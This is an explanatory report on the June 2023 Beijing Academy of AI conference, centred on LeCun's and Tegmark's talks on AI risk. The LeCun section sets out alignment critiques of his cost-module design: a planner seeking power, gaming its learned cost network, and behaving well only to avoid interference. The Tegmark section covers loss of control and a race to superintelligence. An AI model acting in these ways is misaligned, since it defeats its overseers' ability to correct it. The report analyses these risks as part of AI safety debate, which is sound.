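# Western AI leaders at the June 2023 Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference

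## The Beijing Academy, its conference and the AI risk debate in June 2023

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research laboratory in Beijing backed by the Chinese science ministry and the city government. Five of the best-known Western figures in the field spoke at its annual conference in June 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks; Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. All five discussed the dangers of advanced AI, though LeCun thought his colleagues overstated them. Altman and Tegmark also asked for China's help in dealing with these dangers.

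### The academy

BAAI was founded on 14 November 2018. Deng reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended the founding, and that the new dean came from Peking University's computer science department. The academy, called "Zhiyuan" in Chinese, grew out of the Zhiyuan Action Plan, Beijing's local response to the 2017 national AI plan. According to DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), the academy's backers included Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, ByteDance, Megvii and Xiaomi. The government contributed funding and data.

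Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called BAAI "a private non-profit organization" in one report on the conference. BAAI also describes itself as a non-profit organization, but "private" is misleading. ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019) explains that a Beijing municipal commission and a district government set up the academy.

In its early years BAAI mostly funded research by others. It planned to choose 300 AI scholars over three years and give each about $71,000 a year. By January 2020 it had chosen 65, of whom only four worked in the private sector. DigiChina noted that the scholars could pursue any project except those on a list that BAAI did not publish.

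Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, doubted in 2019 that BAAI added much to leading-edge research. BAAI's dean had presented a large image dataset as the academy's work, but Ding pointed out that the paper behind it came from Megvii. His "cynical take" was that BAAI partly served to let officials believe they were doing something impressive with AI. He exempted its work on ethics and safety, which had already produced the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. The principles came from a BAAI research centre under Zeng Yi and were among the first guidelines of their kind from a government-backed Chinese organisation.

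The WuDao family of large AI models later gave BAAI a technical reputation of its own. For a time, WuDao held the world record for size, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) dates the record to 2021, while China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) credits it to WuDao 1.0 and dates it to 2020. The record got BAAI noticed abroad, although a high parameter count does not make a model good. BAAI released WuDao 3.0 as open source at the 2023 conference.

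Knight (2023) reported in WIRED's newsletter that Huang still ran the academy in June 2023 and that Zhang Hongjiang chaired it. Zhang's title had changed by October, when Tsinghua AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, listed him as an adviser to the academy.

### Why researchers came

BAAI's first conference, in 2019, drew 1,500 people, including more than 100 experts from seven countries, according to ChinAI. The 2022 conference took place online over three days. Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022) reported more than 200 experts, among them the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Adi Shamir, so the 2023 conference was not the first to have a Western laureate on the programme. According to China Policy, people in the field had nicknamed the event the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the television variety show that much of China watches at the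 lunar new year.

*Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*, published by ETCentric, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that described the conference as one of China's most prominent forums for bringing Chinese and Western researchers together. Speakers could address the main Chinese universities and technology companies at once, and could do so by video without travelling. Most of the programme covered subjects other than catastrophic risk, from language models and chip design to self-driving cars and the life sciences. Synced notes that the creators of widely used models and datasets, such as T5 and LAION-5B, came to explain their work.

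The 2023 BAAI conference devoted a whole day to extreme risks from AI, a subject that had not been common enough to get a dedicated discussion at earlier BAAI conferences. *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), a forum post that reproduces the executive summary of an October 2023 report by the Beijing organisation Concordia, says that some Chinese experts had voiced such worries as early as 2016.

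### The debate in the months before

Three terms recur in all the talks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey led by Peking University researchers, defines it almost identically as making systems behave "in line with human intentions and values". Alignment is difficult because training rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. For instance, a chatbot that learns from human ratings may learn to flatter if people rate flattery highly.

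Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as people. Nobody claimed to have built it in June 2023, although Tegmark cited a paper in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of it in GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a civilisation, up to human extinction. This could happen if somebody uses a powerful system as a weapon or if people lose control of the system. This risk is separate from the faults chatbot users already knew, such as false answers and offensive text, though the same companies have to deal with both.

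ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, turned these specialist terms into front-page ones. The company did not offer it in China, but people there found ways around the restriction, and Global Times (2023) described the AI boom that followed as sweeping China along with the rest of the world. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, told an AI conference in Beijing that summer that ChatGPT would usher in a "new industrial revolution", according to CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. The Wall Street Journal put Chinese generative AI, which produces text or images, one to two years behind American systems. But Robin Li, the head of Baidu, warned about losing control of advanced AI in a speech on 26 May, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*.

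In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tegmark told his Beijing audience that this limit was so high that it would mainly have affected a few Western companies. More than 1,000 people signed the letter, including BAAI's director. It did not lead to a pause, but it prompted public debate about how fast AI was being developed, and many in the hall knew Tegmark because of it.

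Hinton left Google at the start of May. He had come to think that machines might overtake human intelligence much sooner than he once expected, and he wanted to talk about it freely. His change of mind carried unusual weight because his research underlies most present-day AI.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *AGI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Hinton, Bengio and Altman among the signatories, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Several Chinese researchers also signed. The statement proposed no remedy, which made it easy to sign for people who would never have agreed on a pause, but also left open what governments should do. Altman spoke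 in Beijing eleven days later.

Relations between the American and Chinese governments were poor at the time. In October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips for training AI models and of the equipment for making them. American firms also needed a licence to export controlled technology to foreign organisations on the US Entity List, which included the telecommunications company Huawei, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and BAAI's backer Megvii. BAAI itself was added in 2025. Export rules do not forbid anyone to give a talk, and people from Huawei and iFlytek spoke at the same conference as people from Nvidia, although neither company could legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

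### The programme

The conference took place in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district. Synced gives the dates as Friday 9 and Saturday 10 June, and Global Times also described a two-day event. Only China Policy says it ran until 11 June, but every talk relevant to this report took place on the first two days.

Wu Zhaohui and Yu Yingjie, a deputy mayor of Beijing, spoke at the opening ceremony. China Policy counted more than 200 scholars and practitioners taking part, some of them online. That figure probably leaves out the audience, since 1,500 people came in 2019. About a dozen participants were notable figures from the United States and Britain. Western companies with people on the programme included OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, DeepMind, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Midjourney and Stability AI. The Chinese participants included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zhang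 Yaqin, a former president of Baidu.

| Speaker | Day | Talk | In the room or on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun (Meta and New York University) | 9 June | "Towards Machines that can Learn, Reason & Plan" | Video |
| Max Tegmark (MIT) | 9 June | "Keep AI under control" | In the room |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | 10 June | Opening speech of the safety forum, with questions | Video |
| Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | 10 June | Dialogue with Andrew Yao | Unconfirmed |
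| Geoffrey Hinton (University of Toronto) | 10 June | "Two Paths to Intelligence", closing the safety forum | Unconfirmed |

The entries for LeCun and Tegmark rest on a transcript in PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), in which LeCun apologises for not being there in person and Tegmark says how happy he is to be back in China. Synced describes Altman's face on a large screen in a packed auditorium. The evidence for Hinton is thinner. Knight wrote that Hinton was "also present", but the previous sentence counted Altman, who spoke by video, among those who attended, so it is unclear from the phrase whether Hinton travelled. Synced does not say where Hinton or Russell spoke from. Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) confirms that Russell's dialogue with Yao took place on 10 June (Yao Qizhi is Yao's Chinese name).

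Altman, Russell and Hinton all appeared at the AI Safety and Alignment forum, which ran all day Saturday. LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), an advance notice, listed a 9 a.m. start for the forum and a 4:40 p.m. start for Hinton. It also listed Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the writer Brian Christian. The notice shows only what the organisers planned, but the Wall Street Journal reported that someone from Anthropic spoke.

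Concordia AI co-hosted the full-day safety forum with BAAI, according to the closing slides of a 2024 report from Concordia. Concordia is a social enterprise in Beijing and says it is the only one in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. It says it takes no money from governments or political groups but has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. LongPort's notice lists Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, under his Chinese name, Xie Minxi, which supports the claim that Concordia was involved in the forum.

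Tse had connections on both sides. SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2023), a contributor's profile, describes him as an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and a former adviser to the Partnership on AI, an American one. Those contacts may have helped to fill the programme, but Concordia's slides do not show who invited whom. The slides do rule out a purely Western or purely state initiative.

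### The sources

The press accounts of these talks are not based on a polished transcript, so some of the quotations may be inexact. PingWest's text is the fullest source for 9 June and covers both talks and the questions that followed. It consists of live captions, labelled as a rough draft that may not be verbatim. ChatGPT appears as "Chet, JVT", and the text breaks off in several places because the screen froze. PingWest acknowledges that ChatGPT wrote the Chinese summary printed above the captions. The captions are reliable enough for following an argument, but much less reliable for exact phrases or technical names.

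Synced covers both days and is the main source for Hinton. It gives much of its space to BAAI's new products, in a tone close to the host's publicity. Its errors matter more than PingWest's because they are plausible enough to mislead readers. Altman appears to call for "API governance" and "API safety", an API being the interface through which one program uses another, but other passages in the same article show that he was talking about AGI. Hinton appears to warn that bad actors will use AI for "manipulating electrodes". The word must be "electorates", because he goes on to say that they already do it in the United States and many other places. Global Times had a reporter at the event and quotes Altman's speech at length, which provides a check on Synced. However, it is a state-run paper and favours quotations that flatter China or call for cooperation.

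## Yann LeCun on 9 June: current systems are limited and better ones can be made safe

LeCun was the first of the five to speak and the least worried. He and the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had already criticised the proposed six-month pause in a public conversation, recorded in *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. In Beijing he argued that the language models behind ChatGPT had a flaw that could not be fixed. He then described a different kind of system, which he had sketched in a paper about a year earlier, and argued that it would be more capable and easier to control.

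### The case against language models

LeCun criticised autoregressive models, which produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time and add each new token to the input for predicting the next. Developers train such a model by removing the last token from a passage and adjusting the network until it predicts that token well. They repeat this over a trillion tokens or more. According to PingWest's transcript, LeCun called the models' performance amazing and recommended them for writing code and first drafts, especially to people working in a second language. But he would not rely on them for facts. When a colleague asked one about a rap album LeCun had supposedly released, it produced a story about the album.

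He traced such mistakes to several causes. A model trained only on text misses what people know about the physical world but never write down, although Tegmark, who spoke next, presented evidence that language models do form some internal model of the world. Current systems also perform a roughly constant number of computational steps between input and output, whereas a person can think longer about a harder problem. LeCun considered autoregression the "major flaw" and supported this with a short probability argument.

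Picture every possible answer to a question as a path through a branching tree, with one token at each branch. Only a small part of the tree contains correct answers. Suppose that each new token has a chance e of leaving that part, independently of the tokens before it. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun put no numbers into the formula, but it is easy to do so:

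| Chance of error per token (e) | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 500 tokens | Correct at 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.7% | practically never |
| 0.001 | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

A page of English is about 500 tokens. A model that gets one token in a hundred wrong would almost never finish a page correctly, and one that gets one in a thousand wrong would succeed about three times in five. Dividing the error rate e by ten lets a model write about ten times as much at the same reliability, so better training only postpones the failure. LeCun said the only remedy within this design was to make e as small as possible, and he concluded that researchers had to replace the design.

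### Two assumptions behind the formula

The arithmetic is right, but it requires that errors be independent, which LeCun stated as an assumption, and that an answer that has gone wrong stay wrong.

Token errors are unlikely to be independent. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, carry almost no risk of error, while a few decide whether the answer is right. Errors also cluster in hard questions. Suppose the model never errs on nine questions in ten, but has a 10% chance of error at every token on the tenth. Averaged over all questions, the initial chance of error is still 1% per token, and LeCun's formula would give under 1% correct answers at 500 tokens. The true figure would be about 90%, because the model gets every easy question right however long the answer is. An average error rate is therefore of little use for predicting the accuracy of long answers unless one also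 knows how the errors are spread.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on what counts as a correct answer. It holds if every token must be right, but if only the conclusion matters, a model can make a false step, correct it after producing an impossible total, and still give the right answer. If a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability r, the chance that it is on track levels off at r / (r + e) as the text gets longer. With e at 0.01 and r at 0.05, that is 83%. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero, so the chance keeps falling towards zero.

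LeCun himself mentioned one way to raise r, which is to connect language models to calculators, search engines and databases that can supply right answers from outside the model. He had co-written a review of such methods. Developers have since let models run the code they write and read the error messages, and have trained models to produce long intermediate reasoning, including checks, before the final answer. This reasoning also weakens his point about a constant number of steps. The limit applies to each token, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of working does roughly a thousand times as much computation as a model that writes one.

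Some errors cannot be corrected. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), an article from the Italian site TuttoTech, gives the example of an AI agent that sends a contract to the wrong person. LeCun's warning still largely applies to tasks like that and to long tasks with no feedback. But he gave no measured value of e and did not discuss how models might recover from errors, so the formula cannot show that autoregressive models cannot be fixed.

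### A system that plans before it acts

LeCun's alternative started from how children learn. A five-month-old shows no surprise when a toy car rolls off a platform and seems to float, but a ten-month-old stares at it, having learned that unsupported objects fall. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. LeCun thought machines lacked the world model these learners have, an internal representation of how things work that lets a system predict the results of an action.

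His paper builds a complete agent around such a model. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* counts six modules. A configurator sets up the other five for the task at hand, and a short-term memory stores past states and their costs, as LeCun (2022) explains in his slides for an earlier lecture. The other four do the planning:

1. The perception module turns camera images or other input into a representation of the current state of the world, s[0].
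2. The actor generates a candidate sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model computes the state that would follow from each action: s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module gives every predicted state a number, which is higher the worse the state is, and the system adds the numbers up.
5. The system changes the actions so as to lower the total, and goes back to step 3 until it has found a good plan.

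Step 5 relies on LeCun's assumption that all the modules are differentiable, which means one can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost. The system adjusts only the planned actions, not the networks' learned weights, and does so for each new situation as it arises. Engineers call this model predictive control. LeCun also included a faster mode in which the system goes directly from perception to action without using the world model. He compared this mode to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is quick and automatic thought, and the planning mode to System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

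The hard part is learning the world model. By 2016, LeCun's group had tried training a network to predict the next frames of a video, but the predicted frames were blurry. Many different futures can follow the same frames, so the network predicts an average of them. Text avoids this problem because a model can assign a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, while nobody can list every possible image.

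LeCun therefore proposed a system that predicts less detail, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Encoder networks turn the first part of a video, x, into a list of numbers, Sx, and the second part, y, into another list, Sy. A predictor then estimates Sy from Sx. The encoders can leave out details that do not matter for the task, such as the changing light on a cup that a robot is about to grasp. An extra input to the predictor represents everything the system cannot know, and varying it produces different possible futures.

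This creates a new problem LeCun called collapse. If the encoders output the same numbers for every video, the prediction is always perfect but the system has learned nothing. His group's method, VICReg, adds two penalties during training. One applies when the standard deviation of any component of Sx or Sy across a batch of examples falls below 1, which forces the outputs to vary. The other pushes the covariance between components towards zero, so that they do not all carry the same information. LeCun reported that a JEPA trained on partly masked images reached about 81% on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test.

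LeCun asked the audience to stop using generative models to learn about the physical world, and to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, only where planning was impossible. The transcript quotes him as calling reinforcement learning "extremely efficient", but he must have said "inefficient", since he had opened the talk by complaining that it needs an "insane amount of trials".

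Planning every muscle movement would take far too long for most tasks, so LeCun wanted a stack of world models, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail. His example was a trip from his office in New York to Beijing. At the top level, the quantity to minimise is the distance from Beijing, and the plan has two actions: go to the airport and catch a plane. Going to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and take a taxi. Getting to the street means standing up from the chair, walking to the exit and opening the door, and the levels continue down to millisecond-by-millisecond control of the body. LeCun said that nobody had built such a system or proved that it could work.

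### Why hard-wired costs would make it controllable

The cost module has two parts. One holds costs that engineers would hard-wire and the system could never change, which is where LeCun wanted to put the safety guardrails. The other holds costs for the current task, which could be trainable. Since the system picks actions that minimise the total cost, it would reject a dangerous plan before carrying out any of it. For instance, if a household robot could fetch coffee faster by knocking over a child, the predicted collision would add a large cost and the robot would go around.

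LeCun said that this could guarantee that the system's output meets the safety criteria, and that autoregressive models offer no comparable guarantee. Their developers train them on examples of good behaviour, but nothing ensures that the behaviour carries over to a new prompt. In slides from the following year, available in Chinese translation on a Beijing Normal University site, LeCun (2024) described the requirement as safety by design, not by fine-tuning. At the conference he added that such systems would have something like emotions, since predicting a bad outcome resembles fear, but that well-designed cost functions would keep them "subservient to humans".

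"Guarantee" is too strong, even by LeCun's own description. The system minimises the cost of the states it predicts, so if its world model wrongly predicts that the child will step aside, it can accept the dangerous plan. If safety is one cost among several, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it, unless the engineers make it an absolute limit. Someone also has to write a cost function that captures what people mean by "safe".

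### The exchange with Zhu Jun

Zhu Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University and BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning, chose the questions for the remaining ten minutes. He first asked whether factual errors were unavoidable in generative models, since people want varied output and the training data may contain conflicting facts. LeCun replied that fixing the problem would require abandoning autoregressive generation. He said that a speaker plans a talk before choosing the words, and that machines would have to do the same.

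Zhu then turned to the cost module. He had read LeCun's paper and shared an online commenter's worry that the module might not work as specified. His screen froze as he began to describe what the agent might do in that case, but LeCun had understood. LeCun answered that designing the costs would not be trivial but should be "fairly straightforward" with careful engineering. Engineers could train some of the costs, he said, by having people rate many of the system's outputs and training a network to predict the ratings. He called aligning the costs with human values "eminently doable" and said that getting them wrong once would not let AI systems escape and take over the world, because engineers would have many ways to refine them before deployment. Zhu said, "I agree with that," and moved on to a technical question.

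LeCun seems not to have noticed how much his answer concedes. He said himself that developers of language models call a network that predicts human ratings a reward model, and he had just called language models uncontrollable. He would use the network at every decision, not only during training, but the planner would then constantly search for actions that score well on a learned imitation of human judgement, including actions unlike any that people rated.

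Zhu next asked whether symbolic logic could help to express constraints, and LeCun gave a similar reply. He preferred to keep everything differentiable and, when the desired objective is not, to minimise an approximation that is. Image classifiers are normally trained this way, but for safety the approximation adds another gap between what people want and what the system minimises.

Zhu finally asked about a debate in Toronto that month, where LeCun would argue against Tegmark that AI was not an existential risk. LeCun said that the risks existed but that careful engineering could reduce or remove them. He compared asking now whether superintelligent AI could be safe to asking an aeronautical engineer in 1930 whether turbojets could be. The engineer would have answered, "What is a turbo jet?" After decades of work, LeCun said, twin-engine aircraft cross oceans with remarkable safety. Zhu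 thanked him and began a remark "as engineer" but did not finish it. His recorded agreement therefore concerns the cost module, and he gave it as a moderator short of time.

The comparison with jets weakens the claim that superintelligence can never be safe, because people who make that claim are also judging a machine that nobody has designed. It gives weaker support to the claim that superintelligence will be safe. Engineers learned to build reliable jets partly from jets that failed, and each failure was visible and left the rest of the world intact. LeCun expects AI to develop in the same way. Before the Toronto debate, he told The Hub (2023), a Canadian publication, that researchers would first build systems less intelligent than people, run them in isolation and switch them off if necessary. If researchers could not make more powerful systems safe, he said, they would not build them.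 He also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, citing orangutans as clever animals that have no such wish. Hinton came to the opposite conclusion in his own Beijing lecture.

### Whether anyone would notice a wrong objective in time

A month before the conference, Steven Byrnes, who researches how to align brain-like AI, published a detailed reply to LeCun's paper, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023). He accepts the architecture for the sake of argument and asks what would go into the hard-wired cost. LeCun's paper suggests drives such as hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues that a capable planner with any of these drives has a reason to get control over its own situation, since people might bore it or decline to recharge it. It doesn't need a wish to dominate, because power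 is useful for almost any goal, an argument known as instrumental convergence.

The paper also suggests social drives, such as finding people's joy rewarding. In Byrnes's account of how one might build these, people label video frames for signs of joy, praise or pain, and engineers train a network on the labels, then freeze it inside the cost module. A system that minimises this cost would score very well by strapping people to beds on a morphine drip so that they praise it all day. It might also discover that videos with certain odd textures get a very high score from the network, and make such videos for itself. In both cases the planner finds situations far from anything in the training data, where the network's scores are least reliable. Byrnes thinks this would be hard to fix even with a working example to test.

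One of the readers who raised objections pointed out that LeCun's cost module takes its input from the world model, not from raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce, though not remove, the problem of unreliable scores. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the design that might answer him. Byrnes also conceded in the discussion that LeCun's design makes it clear which component holds the world model and which evaluates outcomes, so people can intervene on each. These replies improve the odds of writing a good cost but provide no way to find out that a cost is bad.

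*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records an earlier online argument in which LeCun faced this point. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they needed a way to change objectives quickly when problems appeared. Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks and had later stopped maximising time spent in the app. Russell answered that this proved his own point, because competent engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people and were lucky that they could reset it.

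The Facebook case supports LeCun's view that a bad objective can be corrected, but also Russell's concern about detecting it in time. Facebook changed course only after the objective had been running on a very large scale. Whether later correction is good enough depends on how much damage a system can do before anyone notices. LeCun's gradual tests could miss a flaw in the objective while a system is too weak to find the situations in which the flaw matters. A stronger system might also behave well only to keep people from interfering. Yoshua Bengio, who took part in the argument, suggested that LeCun would be content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem but that Russell would not, given what was at stake.

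LeCun's paper is also in tension with his argument in the debate with Russell. In the paper, he says that the hard-wired cost must be immutable, even to outside modification, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. In the debate, he relied on people's ability to change objectives quickly. The two positions could both hold if engineers replaced the cost only between versions, but then a bad objective would stay in place until the next version.

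### The five-year forecast and LeCun's work since

In reply to Zhu's first question, LeCun predicted that, "certainly within 5 years", "nobody in their right mind would be using autoregressive LLMs" (large language models). He repeated the prediction to The Hub two weeks later, saying that more controllable systems able to plan would replace them. The forecast runs until June 2028, but as of late 2026 it looks very likely to fail. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, both autoregressive, are still among the most widely used AI systems. *Meta, l'IA che prevede il mondo*, although sympathetic to LeCun's approach, describes language models that can reason about complex problems, use outside tools and complete tasks in several steps. Developers have added much to the models of 2023 but kept the autoregressive component, which LeCun said nobody could fix.

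LeCun told Zhu that if superintelligent systems were going to be autoregressive language models, "then of course we should be scared", because they are not controllable. He was calm because he expected a different architecture to take over. He still expects language models to fall short of human-level intelligence, so he can remain calm. But anyone who agrees that they are not controllable and doubts that they will fall short has reason to worry.

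LeCun has since left Meta to build world models at his own startup, AMI. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports from a July conference that LeCun considers language models a dead end. This claim is weaker than the forecast, because people could keep using language models for decades even if the models never reach human-level intelligence.

His alternative has made progress. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a world model with 1.2 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video and a million images, then trained a version of it on about 62 hours of robot data. According to *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo*, this version completed 65% to 80% of tasks in which a robot arm had to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. It worked in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data, and ran up to thirty times faster than Cosmos, a world model from Nvidia. The tasks were simple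 and the settings controlled. In October 2026 LeCun and four colleagues published H-JEPA, which stacks several such models. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below, and its predictions serve as intermediate goals for that lower level, much as in the trip to Beijing.

Other researchers agree that world models are needed but disagree about their design. In November 2026 MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, released PAN 2, which predicts changes in an internal representation, as a JEPA does, but then reconstructs the video. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) explains that this lets people check the predictions against what really happens. AMI, by contrast, claims that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, according to 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* (2026), a Chinese report from a machine-learning conference.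 The results for V-JEPA 2 measure how well robots complete tasks. They do not test whether hard-wired safety costs would restrain a powerful planner, so that part of the Beijing talk remains a proposal.

LeCun's opinion of those who warn about AI has hardened. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than everything else. On 22 November 2026 he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments would outlaw open models, which anyone can download and modify, and leave him in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) contrasts this with a July statement in which Amodei said Anthropic had never advocated such a ban.

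## Max Tegmark on 9 June: shared danger as a reason to cooperate

Tegmark spoke straight after LeCun and was far more worried. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could wipe out humanity. In his view, the shared danger gave China and the United States a reason to work together. He had already made part of his case in Beijing the day before.

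### The discussion at Tsinghua

On the morning of 8 June, Zhang Yaqin, head of Tsinghua University's AI institute, AIR, hosted Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Cambridge. All three had signed the statement on extinction nine days earlier. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023), they agreed that nobody fully understands why modern AI works so well, so nobody can reliably predict what it will do. That may be tolerable in a chatbot, but it would be catastrophic in a system that controls nuclear weapons. They also agreed that safety research was falling behind because profit-seeking companies, not policymakers, controlled AI development.

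Krueger said that AI was not a zero-sum game and that people should slow the "AI arms race". Tegmark wanted to use AI to explain AI systems and help prove them safe. Zhang offered three principles, "responsive, resilient, and responsible", and asked researchers to put ethics above technology. The host institute's account records no disagreement among the three, which is unsurprising because they had just signed the same statement.

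### The suicide race

Tegmark began and ended his conference talk in Chinese, but PingWest's captions include only the English in between. He argued that a species can lose control of its future when it meets a more intelligent one with different goals, as the woolly mammoths and the Neanderthals did. He said this worry was as old as AI and that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had shared it.

The problem had become more urgent since Tegmark's last visit, three years earlier. He had then shown a landscape in which height stood for how hard a task is for machines and sea level for what machines could already do. The sea had since covered much more of the land, including a good deal of programming. He argued that once machines could do AI research, they might produce their own successors in a week or an hour instead of a year. Physics would eventually stop this, but only at about a million million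 million times the level of 2023. He said that some colleagues were wondering whether AGI would come within two years, which it did not.

Tegmark thought people had until then taken seriously only the power AI could give them, so everyone wanted to get it first. He believed that accepting that AI could end civilisation would change this. "It doesn't matter if you're American or Chinese if you're extinct," he said, and he called the contest a "suicide race" instead of an arms race. He was hopeful because, once both sides accepted the danger, they would want the benefits of AI without going so fast that they lost control.

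A simple game illustrates the argument. Two countries each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The invented numbers below give the result for one of the countries, and higher is better.

| What the countries do | If the winner keeps control | If nobody can keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This country races, its rival holds back | 4 | −100 |
| This country holds back, its rival races | 0 | −100 |
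| Both race | 1 | −100 |

If the winner keeps control, racing is better whatever the rival does. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival is cautious, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If nobody can keep control, being first is worth nothing, and a country that races against a cautious rival gets −100 instead of 3. If both countries believe this, neither has a reason to race.

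But both governments have to believe in the danger. If one expects to keep control of AI, it will race even if its rival is afraid, and neither will be safe. According to Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, many politicians and defence planners in both countries think that whoever wins the AI race will dominate the world. Tegmark later called the contest a "Hopium War", driven by false hope of control (Nextgov, *‘Team Human’ vs. AI*, 2024). The phrase describes the obstacle well, but his argument for cooperation only works on people who have already given up that hope.

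With these numbers, even a small chance of extinction is enough to support Tegmark's conclusion. Suppose there is a chance p that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 4(1 − p) − 100p, which is more than 3 only if p is below about 1%. But a leader who thought defeat by the rival was as bad as extinction would score both as 0, and would race at any risk below 25%.

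The calculation changes if the rival is already racing. A country that stays out still faces the danger from its rival's machine and gives up its own chance of winning, so it does better to join unless joining makes disaster more likely. Joining could well do that by leaving both sides less time for safety work. With the numbers above, a rise in the risk from 10% to 11% would be enough to make joining a mistake.

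This is why verification matters. If the risk is 5% and a second racer adds nothing to it, a country should hold back unless it thinks its rival is more than about 80% likely to be racing in secret. A suspicious government could easily believe that, since neither country can readily see what the other is training. Tegmark did not explain in Beijing how the two countries could check on each other.

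Tegmark's account of how AI might end humanity raises another difficulty. Before the Toronto debate with LeCun, he told The Hub that AI could outcompete people. Companies with AI chief executives would beat those without, and armies with AI generals would do the same, until people were neither in control nor needed. Each step along that path benefits whoever takes it, and none obviously means death, so the countries keep behaving as if the winner will stay in control.

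Tegmark compared the problem to climate change, which also crosses borders. But a country that pollutes keeps the profit and shares the damage with everyone else, while a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would be destroyed along with its rivals. That gives each country a stronger reason to cooperate, but it also makes cooperation more fragile, since a single country that defects could kill everyone.

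Tegmark has kept using the phrase. He later predicted that the United States and China would halt the race and push other countries to sign a moratorium on AGI until someone solved the control problem, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. As of late 2026 no such treaty exists.

### Looking inside a neural network

Most of the talk was technical. Tegmark divided the control problem into making an AI system do what its owner wants and making sure owners do not want harmful things. He cited LeCun's laptop, which had crashed during the previous talk, as a machine that did not do what its owner wanted.

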